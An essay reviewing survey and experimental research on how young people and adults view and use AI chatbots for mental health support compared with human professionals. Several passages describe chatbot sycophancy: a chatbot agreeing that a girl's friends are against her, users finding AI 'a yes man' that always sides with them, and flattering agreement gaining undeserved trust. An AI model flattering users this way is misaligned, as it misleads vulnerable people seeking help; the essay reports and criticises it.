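The Week's *More teens trust AI than therapists for mental health* reports an early 2026 Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. It found that 51% found it easy to discuss mental health with a chatbot, compared with 49% for health care professionals and 37% for psychologists. More than three in five AI users described AI as a "life adviser" or "confidant".

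The headline is wrong because the respondents were asked how easy a chatbot is to talk to, not whether they trust it. Trust would show in what a person does after the conversation. Someone can find a chatbot easy to talk to because it won't phone a parent or look shocked, and because they will never meet it in a corridor.

The professionals' scores suggest the same. Family doctors probably scored higher than psychologists because young Europeans have met a doctor, whereas seeing a psychologist means admitting that something is seriously wrong, and not because they think a doctor understands depression better. "Confidant" is a stronger word than "easy", and "life adviser" comes closer to trust, but the survey did not establish whether users acted on the advice.

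*Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* (Kuhlmeier, Bauch and colleagues, 2025) reports 2021 interviews with 14 people in Germany aged 14 to 17 who had depression or had recovered from it. Twelve said they would be less anxious about using a chatbot than about seeing a human therapist. Most had been in therapy, where their experiences included condescending therapists and breaches of trust. Some feared that a therapist would judge them, or thought their problems were not serious enough to deserve help. The chatbot they tried mostly offered buttons to press, so their preference had little to do with how well it could converse. The researchers excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, for whom ease of talking may matter most.

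Chan and Tse similarly suggest, from their pupils' answers, that an anonymous chatbot may appeal in Hong Kong because pupils are reluctant to disclose emotions, not because they are confident in what AI can do. A 17-year-old American quoted by Edutopia worried that she annoyed her friends because she kept returning to the same situation. "I don't feel like I'm annoying Sonny," she said. Sonny is a persona on the school service that Sonar runs, and its replies come from trained human coaches. So these services are easy to talk to at least partly because the listener is on duty and is not a friend, and that can be true of a human listener too.

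Young people with more experience of care want more than convenience from AI support. For *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held online workshops in Australia with 32 young people. Those who gave their age were between 18 and 30, and most had experienced mental health problems. They tried a chatbot called Mia, first built for professionals, and some gave it vague or difficult problems to try to break it. They feared that AI could not understand complicated lives and that care would lose its human touch, and one said it "can't outright replace actual psychologists and psychiatrists". They also wanted a warm tone, so they were asking for a chatbot that sounds human in a service where people still provide care.

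Most of the things that would earn participants' trust could be checked. They wanted to see how the chatbot had interpreted their words, how it reached a recommendation and what research supported it. They could imagine using the chatbot to find a service, prepare for a session or learn about a treatment. One participant said that without accuracy "it's pretty worthless". These concerns are about reliability, which the Ipsos question doesn't cover.

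### What secrecy means for supervising adults

In the RAND survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one, which is about 12% of all those surveyed. At these rates, nearly six in a group of 30 would have asked a chatbot, and three or four of them would have told no one. About a third of those who asked a chatbot had told someone, but that could have been a friend, so the share whose parents or teachers know is probably smaller.

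Young people who don't tell adults that they asked AI for advice aren't necessarily hiding it. Few people mention what they typed into a search engine, and adults may not have asked. But an adult who doesn't know about the advice can't correct it. For example, a teacher might notice that a girl now eats lunch alone without knowing that a chatbot agreed with her that her friends are against her.

Therapists may also be unaware that their clients use chatbots. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed first-year psychology students in Belgium. Of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 42 were or had been in therapy, and 35 of them had not told their therapist. Half of the 42 had finished therapy, some perhaps before they ever used a chatbot, so the figure may overstate concealment. For those still in treatment, a therapist may be planning sessions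 without knowing that the client also gets advice from a chatbot.

Young people who turn to chatbots for mental health advice are often the ones adults most need to know about. In the Bath study, students with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on chatbots. Langreo (2026) reports a similar association among school students in *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*, though this may only mean that unhappy students look for help. Young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months also had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot. In England, too, AI mostly adds to other sources of help, according to Sandle. A doctor or school counsellor who already sees a pupil therefore has a good chance of learning about chatbot use by asking, and the RAND researchers recommend that adults ask.

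Schools could also monitor the conversations, as Alongside does when it alerts a counsellor. That alert may be the most useful thing the program does for a pupil in danger. But several of the Hong Kong pupils valued anonymity, and one asked whether a chatbot can "truly keep our secrets". A pupil who chose a chatbot so that nobody would find out has good reason to stop using the school's version and use ChatGPT at home instead.

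## Whom do adults prefer for themselves, and what reasons do they give?

Most American adults would rather see a human professional than use an AI for their own mental health. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 66% said they would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist in place of an in-person visit, including 49% who would be very uncomfortable. Another 23% would be comfortable, close to the 24% of parents who accepted AI treatment for their child. When asked about quality, 55% said AI is worse at therapy than human professionals, 14% said it is about equal, and 10% said it is better. Half expected AI to still be worse in ten years.

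Adults are also more likely to think chatbots hurt other people than help them. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. For depression, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for support, 17% said the reverse, 14% said neither and 33% were not sure. Opinion was a little harsher for loneliness (39% hurt, 19% help) and milder for stress (29% hurt, 22% help).

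### Young adults use chatbots more and worry about them more

KFF (2026), a US non-profit that studies health policy, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 16% had asked an AI tool for information or advice about their mental health. The share was 28% among people aged 18 to 29, 18% among those aged 30 to 49 and 8% among those aged 50 and over.

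The youngest adults are also the most likely to tell Pew that chatbots do harm. These are the answers on depression, with a last column calculated from them:

| Age | Chatbots do more to hurt | More to help | Not sure | "Hurt" among those who chose hurt or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 41% | 23% | 20% | 64% |
| 30–49 | 36% | 20% | 30% | 64% |
| 50–64 | 34% | 15% | 35% | 69% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 8% | 46% | 80% |

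More under-30s than older people say that chatbots hurt, and more also say that they help, because far fewer are unsure. Among people who chose a side, the oldest are the most negative. Under-30s are most critical of chatbots' effect on loneliness, with 49% answering "hurt", compared with 32% of people over 65.

Pew asked about people who use chatbots, not about respondents' own experience. A 24-year-old who has watched a friend withdraw into long AI chats could answer "hurt" and still ask ChatGPT how to get through a bad week.

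In YouGov polls, the share of adults who were very concerned that AI would worsen mental health problems rose from 35% in June 2025 to 43% in spring 2026, and from 29% to 45% among under-30s. Yet the share of under-30s who would be comfortable with an AI therapist also rose, from 23% in August 2025 to 37%. YouGov interviewed about 1,100 people in each 2026 poll, probably only a couple of hundred of them under 30, so the changes among under-30s are less precise than they look. They are still large enough to suggest that general worry about AI does little to stop young adults from considering it for themselves.

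### Rating a professional and a chatbot on the same scale

Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49. Respondents completed a sentence beginning "If I had a mental-health concern, seeking help from" by giving ratings on nine seven-step scales between opposite adjectives, such as useless and useful. Each person did this once for human mental health professionals and once for "Generative-AI tools or chatbots", in random order. A random half of the sample imagined having suicidal thoughts instead of a general concern. The researchers averaged the nine ratings into one score for each source of help, with higher scores for more favourable attitudes.

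Professionals scored 1.7 points higher than AI for a general concern and 2.0 points higher for suicidal thoughts. Researchers often judge the size of such a gap with Cohen's d, which divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Here d was 1.2 for a general concern and 1.4 for suicidal thoughts, and by convention, values above 0.8 are large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.2 means that about 88% of the ratings for AI fall below the average rating for professionals. Some people still favour AI, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that nearly a fifth of respondents rated it at least as highly as a professional for a general concern.

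The wider gap between professionals and AI for suicidal thoughts is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither scored significantly differently in the two scenarios. This seems inconsistent with the many parents and pupils who would take minor matters to a chatbot and serious ones to a person. However, each respondent saw only one scenario, so nobody had to compare the two.

Professionals scored higher than AI in every group the researchers examined except heavy users rating help for a general concern. The researchers counted 99 people (5.5%) as heavy users, who used AI for their mental health concerns every day, or for longer sessions several days a week. The 56 who rated help for a general concern gave AI 5.56 out of 7 and professionals 5.29. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, and they may like both about equally. The scores were close because heavy users thought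 much better of AI than other people did, and as well of professionals. The remaining heavy users, who imagined having suicidal thoughts, still rated professionals higher.

People who had thought about killing themselves in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health concerns, but they had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. Their general ratings of AI were no higher than other people's.

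Most people turn to someone they know before a professional or AI. When Ueda and colleagues let respondents name up to three usual sources of support, about 60% named family and 58% named friends. Generative AI tools were named by 19% and chatbots for mental health support by 6%, while 13% said they turn to no one. Surveys that offer only a choice between a professional and AI therefore leave out the help that most people use.

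### Do AI users stop seeing professionals?

Of the AI users in this sample who had ever seen a professional, 28% (145 of 511) said they now saw one less often than before they began using AI for the same purpose. Another 57% reported no change, and 14% said they went more often.

The 28% does not necessarily mean that AI is replacing therapists, because 118 of those 145 people were former patients. Someone whose therapy ended in the spring and who tried ChatGPT in the summer could truthfully answer "less often". Among the 172 people currently seeing a professional, more had increased their visits (26%) than had cut them (16%).

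Heavy users look more like people who have replaced professionals with AI, since half of them (42 of 83) said they saw professionals less often, compared with 24% of casual users. But losing a therapist could also lead someone to use AI heavily. The answers came from a single survey and relied on memory, so Ueda and colleagues treat them as perceived changes and draw no conclusion about cause.

AI can also lead people to professional care. In KFF's poll, 7% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care. Among people who had used it for their mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional. KFF did not establish how many of the other 58% needed to.

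### Why the headline figures disagree

Published estimates of the share of adults who use AI for emotional help, or would use it, range from 3% to 70%, according to *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The 3% seems to come from a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional in nature. The share of people who have such conversations could be much larger.

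Two international surveys make the evidence less clear. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) gave the same questionnaire to online panels in seven countries in November 2025. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
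| YouGov | US adults, spring 2026 | Has used AI for "therapy" | 6% |
| KFF | US adults, early 2026 | Sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| YouGov | US adults, spring 2026 | Has used AI for advice on a personal matter | 25% |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | US online panel, November 2025 | Has used an AI chatbot for emotional support | 31.5% |
| Ueda and colleagues | US online panel, ages 18–49, October 2025 | Uses AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
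| Yankouskaya and colleagues | Internet users in 35 countries, summer 2023 | Would use AI to talk through a minor mental health challenge | 60.6% |

YouGov's two figures differ fourfold because the questions were worded differently. Many people who have asked a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister would not call it therapy. KFF's 16% also combines several uses. About 11% of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information on a mental health condition, and 9% had used it to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion.

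KFF's finding that 16% use AI at least once a year is hard to reconcile with Ueda's finding that 35% use it every week. Weekly users can't outnumber people who use it at least once a year, so the two figures cannot describe the same population and the same behaviour. Ueda and colleagues asked on how many days in a typical week people used AI to "discuss or deal with" mental health concerns. Two-thirds of the users answered one or two days, and some of them may have rounded occasional use up to one day.

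**Age.** Ueda's team surveyed only people under 50. In KFF's poll, the shares for the two age groups under 50 were 28% and 18%, so KFF's figure for everyone under 50 is somewhere above 20%, still well below 35%.

KFF recruited people through randomly chosen addresses and phone numbers, then weighted the answers to match the US population. Ueda and colleagues used a commercial online panel, and their invitation said the survey was about seeking help for mental health. Of their participants, 70% had seen a mental health professional at some time, and 34% had symptoms of moderate to severe depression or anxiety. People who had been in counselling had about twice the odds of using AI for mental health, so a sample with many of them would produce a high figure for such use. Ueda and colleagues warn that their sample isn't nationally representative.

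Bodner and colleagues found a similar pattern across the surveys they reviewed. The share of people turning to AI for mental health support averaged 19% in the five surveys that verified who was answering, and 36% in the 14 online polls that did not, or did not say. They cite research suggesting that AI bots may produce 30–50% of the responses to such polls. However, the lower average rests on only five surveys, which differ from the others in more than their identity checks. The combined estimate, that about 27% of AI users turn to AI for mental health support, has another weakness, because it mixes shares of all respondents with shares of AI users only.

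Use of AI for health information is rising so fast that older figures are misleading. In June 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI this way at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked the same questions in every country, but the share of respondents who had used AI for emotional support ranged from 20% in France and 21% in the Netherlands to 49% in Spain and 59% in the United Kingdom. The British figure looks doubtful because the British panel was probably far from typical of Britain. Of the 184 British users in the final sample, 45 had a doctorate, compared with 10 of the 184 Americans.

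### What the 35-country survey measured

Yankouskaya and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that they would use an AI service, such as a chatbot, to "talk through a minor mental health challenge". On average, 60.6% agreed, with national figures ranging from 33.0% to 85.9%. This average weights each country equally, regardless of population. More people (75.7%) would use an AI companion to support them in day-to-day tasks, and fewer would let an AI teach their child (49.8%) or diagnose them (45.3%).

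The question's wording and format make a high figure more likely. It asks about a "minor" challenge, and about half of the Hong Kong pupils who would use an AI therapist at all would use it only for minor matters. It offers four degrees of agreement or disagreement but no "not sure" option, which a third of Pew's respondents chose when asked about depression. Respondents could also agree without committing to do anything. The researchers add that online surveys tend to reach city dwellers, educated people and confident internet users, who may be more willing to use AI than others in their countries.

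The answers date from July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, but the press reported them in 2026 as current. Bournemouth University, where the lead researcher works, announced that more than four in ten UK adults were happy to use ChatGPT for their mental health support. Neuroscience News reported that 41% of UK adults and 61% of adults globally were "now comfortable" with ChatGPT as a counsellor. Bizz Buzz's *Global survey finds 41% willing to use AI for mental health support* (2026) presented the UK figure as the global one, although the average across countries was 61%. But the survey statement did not name ChatGPT, and a counsellor does much more than talk through a minor challenge.

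Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers, based on the same survey, give conflicting percentages for how many people would use an AI companion. In the first, the lowest figure for any single country was 50.8%. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the second put the figure for Nordic countries at 32.9%. The two papers probably counted agreement differently, so their percentages are not comparable.

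The sources roughly agree on where people are most willing to use AI: willingness is higher in the Middle East, Africa and much of Asia, and lower in northern Europe. Yankouskaya and colleagues still found differences of nearly 30 percentage points between countries after adjusting for gender, anxiety, loneliness, optimism, life satisfaction and trust in online information. They suggest scarce services, stigma and confidence in institutions as explanations, but did not test them. Dolan quotes the researchers' caution that people who say they would let an AI diagnose them might not do so when facing a real decision.

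### Which adults are more open to AI

KFF asked adults how much they trust AI tools to provide reliable information. Of those who had used AI for mental health, 62% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 16% of those who had not. Only 16% of adults had used it this way, which implies that about 23% of all adults trusted it, the same share that would be comfortable with an AI therapist in YouGov's poll.

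The difference between users and non-users may arise because people who already trust AI are more likely to try it, because a good experience raises trust, or both. Among users, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers they got, but only 27% were very satisfied. The 62% figure is not limited to people who kept using AI, because anyone who tried it within the year counted as a user, even if they disliked it and stopped.

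In the 35-country survey, the strongest predictor of willingness to talk to an AI was trust in information found online. After adjustment, the researchers estimated willingness at 57% among people with fairly low trust in online information and 77% among people with fairly high trust. Women were less willing than men (64% against 71%), and the gap was the same at every level of trust. In the American surveys, Pew found modest or no differences between men and women, and Ueda and colleagues found none in use.

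Ethnic differences in the United States are clearer. In KFF's poll, 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 12% of White adults. Ueda and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for income, education and symptoms. In Pew's survey, Asian adults were the only group more likely to say that chatbots help lonely people than that they hurt them (37% against 25%), though Pew interviewed Asian adults only in English.

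Access to care matters too. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% vs. 14%). Age may explain part of this gap, because young adults are less often insured and use AI more. In Ueda's sample, where everyone was under 50, income made no clear difference to AI use.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked whether people need to trust an AI before they use it. They fitted a statistical model to data from the 1,343 people in their seven countries who had used AI for emotional support. The model linked how these users saw the AI to their trust in it, the benefits they noticed and how often they used it. Among better educated and higher-income users, more trust went with more use. Among older users and those who placed themselves lower on the social ladder, it did not, and use depended on practical benefits such as round-the-clock availability.

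Reliance without trust may also help explain why the lowest-income parents in Pew's survey were the most open to chatbots. The model is based on answers collected at one time from people who already used AI, so it cannot show why they started.

In the same study, users who felt that the AI understood feelings also tended to feel that it shared them and seemed human, which complicates the idea of a "human touch". The researchers had written separate statements on these three qualities, but the answers rose and fell together, so they merged them into one measure, "humanlikeness". Users who gave higher scores on it tended to trust the AI more, especially in Britain and the United States, though privacy and personalised replies also mattered.

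### Why some people prefer a machine

Speed is the most common reason for turning to AI. In KFF's poll, 65% of people who had used it for physical or mental health said wanting quick information or support was a major reason. For 41%, a major reason was looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and for 36% it was feeling more comfortable looking things up privately. Another 19% said they could not afford a provider, and 18% said they had no provider or could not get an appointment, a share that rose to 38% among users under 30. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a provider's, so few chose AI chiefly because they thought it equal to a professional.

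In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used general-purpose AI for emotional support at least weekly, most of them young and living in British cities. For two weeks, participants filled in a diary entry after each relevant conversation, and then they gave interviews. All 24 mentioned convenience, one describing AI as the "quickest option" and another saying that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". Most also had fewer social and privacy worries than when they confided in people.

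These users came to trust the AI more as it became familiar and tailored its answers to them, and because they felt in control of the conversation. But the researchers also found that its personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine. The researchers did not recruit people taking medication for their mental health, so the study provides little evidence about patients with more serious illness.

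Privacy seems to be a reason both to use AI and to avoid it. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Both reactions make sense if people are worried about different listeners, since a company may store what someone types but isn't part of their social circle. One woman in a study of users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, had left therapy after a single visit because she saw her former brother-in-law on the way out and feared her secrets would get back to people she knew.

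*Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether shame draws people to AI. Two of its four authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that is building Ash and that helped fund a third author's research. The researchers emailed Ash users, offered entry in a $500 lottery, and received 1,261 completed surveys. They analysed responses from the 395 people who had written about why they had never seen a professional or what their experience of professionals had been. Nearly three-quarters of these people had spoken to a professional before.

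Two trained readers sorted the answers by the obstacle to therapy they described. Cost or insurance came up in 24%, shame or stigma in 19%, and trouble getting an appointment in 17%. One man wrote that "guys should have it together". Someone else was "terrified of the idea of opening up to someone real" who talks for profit. The absence of a human, which the "human touch" objection counts against AI, made Ash bearable for these people. Others complained about timing, and one said that burning questions "lose relevance when I have to wait several days or weeks".

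People who mentioned shame rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale than people who did not, after adjustment for age, gender and comfort in discussing mental health. Trouble getting an appointment added 0.31 points, and cost made no clear difference. These effects are modest, and all the characteristics in the model together explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings.

Mentioning shame was associated with higher ratings of Ash only among people who had been in therapy. Those who mentioned it gave Ash an average of 4.46, compared with 3.82 for the rest. Among people who had never seen a professional, the average was 3.96 whether they mentioned shame or not. If shame drew people to AI by keeping them away from therapists, it should have raised the second group's ratings too. Some people evidently go to therapy, feel judged there, and then find a chatbot a relief. Several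 described therapists who ignored them or told their parents what they had said as teenagers.

Shame also had little to do with how much people used Ash. Those who mentioned cost had 70% more recorded sessions, and those who had trouble getting an appointment had 64% more. Those who mentioned shame had somewhat fewer, though that difference could be chance. People may find a chatbot helpful because they are embarrassed, but return to it because they lack other options.

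Of the 258 people who compared Ash with their past therapy, 67% rated Ash as more helpful. This figure has little bearing on adults in general, because everyone surveyed had chosen to use Ash, which was free, and people whose therapy had gone well had less reason to sign up. The researchers had also asked former patients for "other thoughts" about mental health professionals, which invites complaints, and people with complaints were likely to prefer the alternative. Stamatis and colleagues also warn that finding something helpful isn't the same as getting better.

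### What people miss when there is no person

Even among Ash's users, 42 wrote about what it lacked or when they would rather have a human. The most common reason, given by 17 of them, was the missing human element. One described a professional as more present, more empathetic and able to give "their full attention". A program is never short of time, so this person may value a professional's attention because the professional could have given it to something else.

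Another 12 said that Ash could not pick up context or non-verbal cues. One wrote, "People can read micro expressions, changes in voice, delays in appointments". A therapist can learn something from a client cancelling twice, but a chatbot that people open whenever they choose has no appointments and so lacks this cue.

Eight people wanted to be challenged. One had used Ash for the same issue as their husband and concluded that "AI always sides with the person using the app", whereas a past therapist had disputed their view. Five others found it too positive, and one didn't want "a yes man". These are complaints about sycophancy, which a developer could reduce without adding a human. Eleven wanted more insight than Ash gave them, and four mentioned mistakes or forgotten details. A better program might correct both failures, and some therapists share them, since other Ash users had left a therapist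 who made them repeat basic facts about their lives.

The counts come from only 42 critics, so they aren't a reliable ranking of what adults in general want from a professional. The written answers do show that some people can value an ability that others would rather a listener lacked. Someone who can read your face can also judge you, and a therapist who is free to disagree may do so on a day when you can't bear it. The man who thinks that guys should have it together finds it a relief to talk to a listener that notices nothing, while the person whose chatbot sided with both spouses finds such a listener a waste of time.

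Stamatis and colleagues note that many theories of therapy hold that facing shame in front of a good therapist helps people recover. If so, a chatbot that spares people the shame may also deprive them of some of the benefit, but only if they would otherwise have stayed in therapy. The researchers suggest that people could use Ash to get used to talking about painful things before they try it with a person, but the researchers did not track how many users went on to see a therapist.

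## Does AI advice lose trust because it is worse or because it is labelled as AI?

Most American adults in YouGov's poll thought AI was worse at therapy than human professionals, though few had tried it for that purpose. People who reject a chatbot's advice may have found it poor, or they may dislike that a machine wrote it. Experiments can separate these reasons, which is rarely possible in everyday life because people usually know whether they are talking to an AI or a person.

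Suppose the mother of the sleepless 13-year-old sends the same question to a psychologist and a chatbot. A blind rating of the two replies can show which one readers prefer, but not how she would feel about the chatbot's reply once she knew its author. Researchers can measure how much that knowledge matters with a label experiment, which changes only the stated author and so can't show who writes better replies.

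Some researchers vary both the text and the label, so each reader sees AI or human text labelled as either one. The label is accurate in two of the four combinations, and comparing those two comes closest to the mother's real choice. All of these designs measure how people judge the replies, not whether the advice would help her son sleep.

### Readers like the AI's words

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public message board where licensed therapists answered people's mental health questions. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 US adults and 23 licensed therapists each rated three pairs, without being told that AI had written some of the answers. Both groups found the AI answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The therapists also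 rated them more professionally acceptable, although many of the differences in this small group would not pass a strict statistical test.

Yet 76% of the 150 adults said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, 16% had no preference and 9% leaned towards AI. The therapists were warier. About a quarter would recommend AI to patients for general information, and 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend it for the kind of advice people get in therapy.

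The two results can be reconciled. Participants correctly identified who had written both answers in a pair 45% to 60% of the time. That is far better than the 16% expected from guessing, but many people who liked an AI answer may still have thought a therapist wrote it. Choosing whom to see also involves more than one written answer. The comparison favoured the AI too, because the therapists were writing to strangers on a message board, and the researchers had checked every answer for harmful content, so participants never saw the kind of reply that might have put them off.

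Most other blind comparisons also favour AI. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and pooled the results of 13 in a meta-analysis. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy than those of doctors, nurses and other health workers. This means a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would be rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

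The results behind that average varied widely. ChatGPT led by 2.08 standard deviations in answering patients' complaints and trailed by 0.99 in answering questions about skin conditions. In every study the raters judged written text, and they were never the patients who asked the questions. Nearly all the studies used measures their researchers had made themselves, often a single question. The one that used a validated empathy questionnaire found a lead of 0.15 standard deviations.

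The professionals also rarely worked under normal conditions. They answered their own patients with access to the medical records in only two of the 15 studies. Dermatologists beat ChatGPT in one, and ChatGPT led by 0.48 in the other, about half its average lead. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, but they are the closest to ordinary care. In the only study that involved licensed mental health professionals, ChatGPT led by 0.97, as rated by a psychology undergraduate and a psychologist intern.

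A second meta-analysis, cited in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), found an AI lead of 0.54 across 19 comparisons. In that paper's first study, people with a psychology background answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Their replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, compared with 4.14 to 4.20 for three AI models.

Part of AI's lead may come from length. The AI answers in Wang's study were much longer than the therapists', and Howcroft and colleagues cite two studies in which shorter AI replies seemed less empathic. Readers may take a long reply as a sign of care, and a therapist needs more time to write one than a chatbot does.

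### The same words under another name

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians rated psychological advice from AI and from experts similarly for quality and empathy, and they identified the source no better than chance. They rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. Their beliefs about the source could have affected their ratings, as an AI label might, but they may equally have liked a reply first and then concluded that an expert wrote it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to assign the label instead of leaving clinicians to guess.

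Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers said came from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a person had written them. Those who suspected that the "person" had used AI gave lower ratings. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, concluded that when people need deep emotional connection, they "still want the human touch" (quoted in BFHU, *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, 2025).

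The effect also appears with a newer model. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project at Stanford, repeated the first experiment with 272 participants and replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label effect was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Both groups still rated the replies' empathy above 8 out of 10 on average, including the people who knew an AI had written them.

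The label affects practical advice too. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people four exchanges between a patient and an online adviser, one about agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave) and the others about smoking, colonoscopy and acid reflux. Participants who believed a doctor had written the advice rated it more reliable and empathic than those who believed it came from an AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment. In the second, those who believed it came from a doctor were also more willing to follow it.

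A third group was told that a doctor and an AI had produced the advice together. This was true, since ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited and checked it. This label lowered the ratings as much as the AI label did, but it did not reduce curiosity about the service. When the second experiment offered a link to the service, 22.9% of this group saved the link, compared with 19.3% of those told the advice came from a doctor and 18.5% of those told it came from an AI. These differences could be due to chance.

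### Which matters more, the words or the label?

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a reply and how it was labelled. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, labelled as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were truthful, people felt equally heard by both, according to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

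In a newer experiment the AI stayed ahead even under an honest label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to rate advice for a friend facing a break-up. These are the average scores for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Who wrote the advice | Readers told "human" | Readers told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.64 | 3.52 |
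| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Correctly labelled AI advice scored higher (3.91) than correctly labelled human advice (3.64). Festor and colleagues report no significant label effect in this experiment, and only limited evidence of one across this and a second experiment with 500 people. But GPT-4's advice scored 0.22 points lower when it was labelled as AI, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is close to what Reis and colleagues found. Festor and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold than usual, and the overall label effect would have been significant at the usual one. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

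The human writers in Festor's study were ordinary participants, and a psychologist might have written better advice. Readers rated the AI higher than these writers for recognising the friend's feelings and seeming motivated to help, but not for seeming to have been through something similar.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for health information. The 142 people they surveyed trusted information written by AI more than information from professionals, but they trusted information labelled as human more than information labelled as AI, whatever its actual source.

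The effect sizes come from different scales, so they can only be compared roughly. In Festor's experiment and the two meta-analyses, the AI's wording was rated 0.4 to 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human writers', and labelling it as AI lowered its ratings by about 0.25 to 0.5. Accurate labelling therefore removes some or all of the AI's lead, depending on how good the human writers are.

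Readers may care most about whether the advice matches what they expected. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice only modestly more credible when the researchers attributed it to a licensed nurse. How intuitive the advice seemed mattered more, whoever it came from. If the mother already believes that her son is just gaming too much, she may trust a chatbot that agrees with her more than a psychologist who asks about bullying. Sycophantic chatbots could therefore gain undeserved trust, and neither blind ratings nor labels would reveal the problem.

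### Patients rating their own psychiatrists

People in treatment, by contrast, were more satisfied with psychiatrists' answers than with chatbots'. In October 2023, Arbanas, Periša and colleagues (2025), in *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots*, had 89 psychiatric outpatients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina put to ChatGPT and a Croatian support chatbot the questions they had already asked their psychiatrist or pharmacist. Patients rated their satisfaction with answers about their disorder at 4.67 out of 5 for psychiatrists and 3.66 for each chatbot. For answers about medication, the ratings were 4.51 for psychiatrists, 3.94 for pharmacists and about 3.45 for the chatbots. Almost half found it easier to ask their psychiatrist than ChatGPT, and 12.5% found ChatGPT easier.

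This study is more relevant to care than a blind rating of Reddit replies because real patients asked about their own illness. But it can't show why they preferred psychiatrists. The patients knew which answers came from a machine, and their psychiatrists already knew them, while the chatbots had only a single conversation with them. Gratitude or caution may have raised the psychiatrists' scores, since the lead researcher worked at a hospital where some of the participants were patients. ChatGPT has also improved greatly since 2023.

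The study does suggest that the blind ratings miss one advantage of psychiatrists, who can take account of how a patient reacted to the last drug when answering a question about a new one. If patients valued this, the chatbots' answers really were worse for them, even if a stranger would think the answers were good.

### Choosing a person and liking the AI's reply more

Most label experiments assign people a reply, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let them choose between human and AI replies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in the night. For each, they picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were accurate.

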